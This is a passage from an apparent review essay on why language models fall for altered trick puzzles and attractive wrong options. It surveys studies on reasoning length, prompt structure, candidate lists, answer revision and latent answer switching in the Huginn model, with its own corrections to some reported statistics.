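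Conditions about what has to be present at the destination were still the hardest. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose to drive only 46 per cent of the time on average. Stating the conditions outright helped the weaker models most. Llama 4 Scout chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than it did on a similar question with an irrelevant clause added.

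In other cases a model detects the altered condition but rejects it. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle in which three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction". All three walk the same way, so they can't collide head-on. Several models gave a probability of 3/4, the answer to the familiar puzzle, and one wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that models treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo.

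The phrase about the ants looks like a mistake, and correcting a user's apparent mistake is often sensible. The condition can have some effect on a model's answer even when a stronger cue or a familiar problem outweighs it, so many of these errors are more than a failure to notice.

### More room to reason

Reasoning models generally do better on altered puzzles than models that answer directly. Of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' 149 altered puzzles, o3 solved 59.7 per cent and GPT-4o solved 29.5 per cent. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra room to reason. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that long reasoning did not seem to help on slightly modified school problems, and that performance often fell by more than 60 per cent, even for DeepSeek-R1 and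 o3-mini.

Li and colleagues varied only the instructions. Telling four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, to think step by step changed the gap between the two columns of the table by at most about one percentage point. Some of these models may already have reasoned at length by default, leaving less to gain.

What a model writes may matter more than how much it writes. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. The model never recommended driving when it got the question alone. It did so 30 per cent of the time when the prompt added facts about the user's car and where it was parked, and 85 per cent of the time when the prompt made it state the situation and the task before answering. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026),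 Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with that last prompt, but only 0 to 30 per cent of the time when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt.

These results suggest that the model needs to write down the purpose of the trip before it answers. However, both studies used only the version in which driving is right, so the prompt might just make the model favour driving. Li and colleagues tested a similar instruction, to break the goal into steps, on both versions of their questions. It raised DeepSeek-R1's score by four percentage points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by about six.

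### A list of candidates and a second look

If models fail because they never return to the right option, listing that option should help, and it seems to on the Cognitive Reflection Test. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among candidate answers, on questions of this type with four options each. Jev chose the right answer 99 per cent of the time. People gave the intuitive wrong answer 55 per cent of the time, but they had the harder task of producing their own answers. The answers are also easy to check, since a 5-cent ball and a 1.05-dollar bat add up to 1.10 dollars and differ by a dollar.

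Where there is no such check, a model can pick a wrong answer even when the right one is on the list. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a test of twelve models on 1,700 questions, with the options presented in eight different orders. Individual models gave the same wrong answer in all eight orders on between 12.1 and 27.0 per cent of the questions.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) comes closest to distinguishing whether a model keeps an answer because it fails to revisit it or because it has no reason to change it. The paper covers medical questions on which a model gave the same answer eight times out of eight. Depending on the test, 13.4 to 22.3 per cent of these unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate on 746 of them changed none. When the model received documents with evidence against its answer, it changed 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of the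 wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the right ones. With irrelevant documents, it changed only 1.0 per cent of the wrong answers.

Telling the model to question its answer did not help by itself, but giving it new information sometimes did. The instruction may not have made the model search seriously for alternatives, but the result fits the majority-vote example, where the model also needs some basis for choosing the right answer.

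As with reflection on drafts, accepting every such change could lower accuracy. If 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the model changes 20 per cent of the wrong ones and 4 per cent of the right ones, it changes 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones. So a change is more useful as a warning that the original answer may be wrong than as a correction.

### Changing an answer without writing

A model can also abandon an attractive answer before it writes anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that reasons by passing its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly, up to 30 times in this experiment. Cui and Ye could read off the model's preferred answer after every pass.

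Cui and Ye gave the model 260 questions with four options each, in 25 different orders. One question says that starfish aren't fish, despite their name, and asks what they are. The model first spread its probability over all the options, then gave "fish" the highest probability, and finally switched to the right answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a switch when one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different option, which became the final answer, later led for at least three.

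The model switched answers in 32 per cent of cases. In 72 per cent of the switches, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, according to a standard measure of sentence similarity. The second closest made up 22 per cent and the least similar 6 per cent. By chance, the closest wrong option would make up a third of the switches, because three of the four options are wrong. Cui and Ye put chance at 25 per cent by counting all four. The observed share is more than twice the correct chance level, which supports the idea that words related to the question bias a model towards an answer early on.

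Only 52 per cent of the model's switches ended on the right answer. This is better than chance, since choosing at random among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time if the abandoned answer was always wrong.

Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34 per cent higher when the model switched than when it did not, and they conclude that revising makes the model more accurate. This is a correlation, and the questions on which the model switched may differ from the others in ways that affect accuracy. The cases without a switch also include those in which the model kept an attractive wrong answer throughout.

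In a further test, they replaced the plausible wrong options with obviously unrelated ones. With plausible options, the model took 54 per cent more passes before its probabilities settled. They summarise this as a 54 per cent reduction with unrelated options, but the reduction is about 35 per cent, since $1-1/1.54=0.35$.

The experiment shows that a language model can give up a tempting answer without writing or deleting a word, although it tested only one small model with an unusual design. Researchers could test whether the extra passes improve the model's answers by comparing its accuracy after each pass across all the questions, including those where it never switched.
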